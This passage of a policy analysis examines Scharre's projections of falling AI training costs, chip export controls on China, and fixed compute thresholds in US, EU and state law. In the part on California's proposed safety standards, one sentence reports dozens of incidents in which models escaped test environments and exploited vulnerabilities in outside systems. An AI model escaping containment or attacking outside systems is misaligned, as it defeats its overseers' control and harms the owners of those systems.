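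Scharre agrees that the wealthiest developers retain a relative advantage if they keep training larger models. Pilz and colleagues add that the size of the advantage depends on the task. Accuracy in recognizing handwritten digits passed 99 percent long ago, so better models add almost nothing and followers catch up. A small lead can matter a great deal in algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

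The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects cheap models to catch up with the best ones, because each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the last. This depends on better methods reaching everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)*, which also models small developers catching up, acknowledges that companies could slow the process substantially by keeping their best methods secret, but it expects convergence in the long run if some progress is still shared. Scharre had the same concern in 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun withholding details of their models.

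### Training on 2020 chips

Scharre's other projection concerns a "hardware-restricted" actor, meaning a developer who cannot buy newer chips. He had China in mind. The export controls covered Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and officials had said the limit would stay fixed as chips improved. He therefore assumes that the restricted developer's price-performance stays at its 2020 level permanently, and that the developer can make up the difference by buying more old chips.

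The restricted developer's cost penalty doubles every 2.1 years. It is nearly fourfold by 2024, when a model that would otherwise cost $280 million costs that developer about $1 billion, and tenfold by 2027. These figures match the text, which has hardware improvements stopping after 2020. The captions of both charts for this scenario give 2022 instead, but that cutoff would make the penalty only about fivefold in 2027.

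Chip prices since then suggest that the penalty depends on which chip the buyer can get. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 offered 3.6 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as the A100 had in 2023, less than the fivefold gap Scharre projected for 2025. But it offered about seven times as much as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the tighter rules of October 2023. These comparisons use peak speeds from specification sheets, and speeds in real training runs differ.

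Scharre concludes that the restricted developer can't keep pace with the frontier but can match its models two to three years later, provided algorithmic improvements stay public. He doesn't show how he derived this, but his growth rates imply it. Algorithmic efficiency doubles three times as fast as chip price-performance, so one year of better algorithms makes up for three years of missed chip progress. By 2026 the restricted developer has missed six years of chip progress, so it needs two more years of algorithmic progress to match a 2026 model for what the original developer paid. For a 2029 model it needs three. The delay grows faster if algorithms improve more slowly. At Patel and Han's slower rate, matching the 2026 model would take more than four years.

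Two worked examples in Scharre's report overstate how far costs fall for the restricted developer. He says that the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model falls from over $10 billion to around $50 million in four years, and that the cost of matching a 2028 model falls from $120 billion to $600 million. He attributes these 200-fold falls entirely to algorithms, but that rate also includes better chips. Algorithms alone would cut the costs about 52-fold, to around $200 million and $2.3 billion. The error doesn't affect the two-to-three-year delay, but the later models stay too expensive for most developers for longer than he suggests.

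### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Capabilities have spread in much less than two to three years on every available measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In 2024, the shortest lag Scharre could cite was seven months, for an open-weight equivalent of GPT-3.5.

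These lags depend on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, since every benchmark reflects what mattered when it was built. They still think the recent progress is real. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), found a 2.7 percent gap in scores between the best US and Chinese models, which doesn't translate directly into a lag in months.

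Falling costs can't explain lags this short. At Scharre's rates, matching a model costs only about a third less after four months and roughly half as much after seven. Developers this close behind must be spending heavily, distilling the leaders' models, or using compute much more efficiently than the leaders.

Scharre's projection of two to three years assumed "maximally effective" export controls, under which a Chinese lab would get no chip better than those of 2020. That condition was never met, so the projection can't be used to conclude that the controls failed. Chinese firms bought A100s before the ban, then roughly 100,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the first rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Buyers also spent about $18 billion on H20s between the start of 2024 and September 2025, according to Epoch AI.

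The rules also changed direction more than once, although Scharre had assumed a fixed limit. The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, relented that summer, and announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

The delay also depends on a restricted developer's budget. If its spending grew as fast as spending at the frontier, Scharre's rates would put it only about a year behind in 2026, even with perfect enforcement. The measured lag also doesn't show how close Chinese labs would have come with unlimited access to chips. A short lag is possible whether the controls had no effect or held back labs that would otherwise have caught up.

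In March 2024, Scharre identified two gaps in the chip export controls. Suppliers were reportedly smuggling banned chips into China, though he said the scale was unclear, and Chinese developers could legally rent the same chips from cloud providers. He wrote that the controls would have to address both to restrain Chinese frontier training.

The US government acted on remote access more than two and a half years later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its new rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company headquartered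 there. To curb diversion, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. It took effect on November 19, 2026, two weeks before Raschka's measurement, so every lag reported so far comes from models trained before the rule restricted remote access.

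## Does a fixed compute threshold keep its purpose as training gets cheaper?

Falling training costs also matter for laws that use a fixed amount of compute to decide which models they cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A company planning to train a model above that threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

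The threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. Scharre points out that officials set it above every publicly known model, not at a level anyone knew to be dangerous. They wanted information about models that didn't exist yet.

Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach the threshold. Scharre estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $155 million in early 2024 and that better chips will bring the cost down to $30 million by 2029. That is still a lot of money, and he expects relatively few developers to train models this large during the 2020s.

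Better algorithms let a developer match a model trained above the threshold while staying below it. Combining both trends, Scharre projects that matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028.

Scharre also writes that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 will perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. But his own growth rate, in which algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, gives about a 52-fold improvement in four years, not 100-fold, so the 2028 model would need 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 100-fold gain would take another eight months. The error has little practical effect, and his cost figures use the correct rate.

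A fixed threshold can therefore become both too broad and too narrow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticizes California's 10²⁶ threshold, predicting that it will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. The piece assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, about half as fast as in Scharre's model.

### Lower it, raise it or leave it alone

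Scharre writes that wider access to the capabilities of a 2024 model "is not necessarily a problem", and he doesn't conclude that fixed thresholds must fail. In his view, the right response depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be and what regulators want the threshold to do.

If models at that level proved dangerous, for instance by helping people develop biological weapons, regulators might restrict their release and lower the threshold as algorithms improved. At Scharre's rate, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, which would take it below 10²⁵ FLOP around the middle of 2026. But regulators can't recall a model that anyone can already download. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the capability might well be public before regulators established that it was dangerous.

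Regulators who want to track only the most advanced models would instead raise the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine a threshold that moves automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year.

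The largest known training run used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the proposed moving threshold would now be close to 10²⁶ anyway. Under such a threshold, developers might not know whether the law covers them until they learn how much compute their rivals have used, which few companies disclose.

Regulators could also keep the threshold at 10²⁶ on purpose, so that it covers later and more capable models. Suppose a frontier model uses 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, as in Scharre's constant-growth projection. Matching it with only 10²⁶ FLOP would require algorithms 100 times as efficient:

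*log₂(100) × 8.4 months = 6.64 × 8.4 months ≈ 56 months*

Scharre rounds this to five years. Until about 2033, anyone training an equivalent model from scratch would have to cross the threshold, even though a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost only about $8 million by then.

That delay depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. It would be about ten years at the 1.57-fold annual gain Patel and Han measured in small models, and two years at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

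Whether a fixed threshold keeps its purpose also depends on how far the largest training runs exceed it. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so at Scharre's rate a developer could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP after about 28 months. Slower growth in the largest runs therefore makes a fixed threshold less useful for this purpose, because developers can sooner match frontier models with runs below the threshold.

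Scharre suggests that keeping the threshold fixed may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. For that to happen, the law would have to restrict what developers above the threshold may do, such as publishing model weights, and not just require them to notify the government.

### How many models are above the line?

The main drawback of a fixed threshold is that it covers more models every year. Epoch AI counted two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but over 40 released in 2023 alone.

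Two forecasts from spring 2025 apply similar reasoning to the thresholds now in law. Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI and divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. The ranges below are 90 percent intervals for Kumar and Manning, and run from the conservative to the aggressive scenario for Epoch AI.

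| Date and source | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimated count cited by Kumar and Manning | about 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI projection | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning projection | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, Epoch AI projection | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

A law could cover more or fewer models than forecast. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model available only in China. But regulators might count modified versions of a model separately, and both forecasts leave those versions out.

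Epoch AI's list of disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch identified another 22 models that it thought were probably below that threshold but could be above it. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP at the time, but Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra now do too.

Four models is well short of even Epoch's conservative projection of ten by the start of 2027. But the count is a minimum, because it includes only models with published estimates. Epoch rated nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, so a regulator relying on public information would often be unable to tell whether a model was above a threshold.

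### What Scharre recommended and what governments did

Scharre recommends that governments build a regulatory framework before AI causes concrete harm, because acting afterward would "almost certainly" be too late. He sees compute as a promising point of control, through chip export controls and rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. He would combine these with controls on trained models, such as export restrictions on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. He also wants regulators to stay flexible.

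These recommendations give a general direction but few details. Scharre doesn't choose among the three options for the threshold, say how much evidence of danger would justify lowering it, or propose a level for export controls on models. Acting before harm appears is also somewhat at odds with lowering the threshold only once models prove dangerous. A reporting requirement could ease this conflict by giving regulators evidence earlier, which was the purpose of the 2023 order.

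The order had little time to produce any reports. *Certified Safe*, a mid-2024 proposal for licensing frontier models, noted that no existing model had reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, about four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first model whose training compute Epoch estimated at above 10²⁶ operations. The reporting requirement also covered planned training runs, so the government may have received some reports before the order was revoked.

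The Biden administration had also tried a version of Scharre's proposal for trained models. Its AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, above which a model's weights would require an export license. It exempted open-weight models, although Scharre had argued that letting Chinese labs download such models negated the chip controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before companies had to comply.

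The European Union chose a lower threshold and attached more duties to it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Kumar and Manning note that EU regulators can also raise or lower the threshold, so the Act already has much of the flexibility Scharre wanted.

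In the United States, the 10²⁶ figure remains in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology says developers must count compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the total.

SB 53 adds a revenue test that puts the heaviest duties on the wealthiest developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers above the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill does not set standards for how safe a model must be.

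Changing California's threshold still takes legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definitions, but the final law only directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must make recommendations every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. New York's legislature used the same 10²⁶ threshold in the bill it passed in June 2025. The New York law's main duties will apply from January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois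 will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

California may soon go further than disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, recommends state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities in outside systems. California had a framework in place before these incidents, as Scharre advised, but is proposing binding standards only after them.

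Congress is also considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model.

The level of the threshold is also in dispute again. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic drafted a bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups. Sacks points out in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that leading models now use about 100 times as much compute as the threshold.

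Scharre's model supports part of this objection. At his prices, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8 million in 2026, which a well-funded startup can afford, so a 10²⁵ threshold is too low to identify only frontier models. It makes more sense if the goal is to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, since at Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, matching that model would now take slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A revenue test like California's could also spare smaller companies the heaviest duties without raising the compute threshold.

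### Is training compute the right thing to count?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that it is an imperfect proxy, since a very large model may be harmless and a small one trained on biological data may be dangerous. But they think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold. In their view, regulators should use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and the safeguards each model needs should depend on tests of what it can do.

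Training compute suits a regulatory threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud providers can help verify it without seeing the model. Capability tests track risk more closely, but developers can run them only once a model exists. Effective compute would account for better algorithms, but it would not work as a legal test because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

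This is a good defense of thresholds that trigger reporting and testing, but it would not justify banning a model solely because of its size, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it would. The filter also has to miss few dangerous models, which is harder now that developers get more of their gains outside pre-training.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these improvements, such as better prompts, need little extra training, and training totals exclude the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

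Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, it added at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. Their advice is much weaker now that reinforcement learning uses more compute. California includes reinforcement learning in its count, but still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions.

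Distillation, which gives a small model much of a larger one's capability with little compute, is harder to deal with. The EU's guidance on the AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this would not include the far greater amount used to train the larger model. New York's June 2025 bill addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

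Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposed regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. The trigger could be, for example, a company's annual spending on AI research and development. This suits the largest companies, whose final training runs now use little of their compute. A test based on total R&D spending would give the same result however a company divided its budget among large runs, experiments and smaller models. Regulating developers would also make it easier to regulate what a company does with unreleased models.

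But a rule based only on company size would miss a small developer that built a dangerous model, and falling training costs make that more likely. California's law doesn't solve this either, because its revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A rich company with a very efficient model could escape the law altogether, and a well-funded lab with an enormous model but no revenue would face only the lighter duties.

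The choice also depends on how much regulators already know. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, much like the 2023 order Scharre analyzed. Including some harmless models creates a relatively small burden when the purpose is to gather evidence, but a far larger one when the rules require testing or licensing.

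California's process for revising its definitions will probably favor simple measures, because the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Raw compute meets both criteria well, even as it becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.
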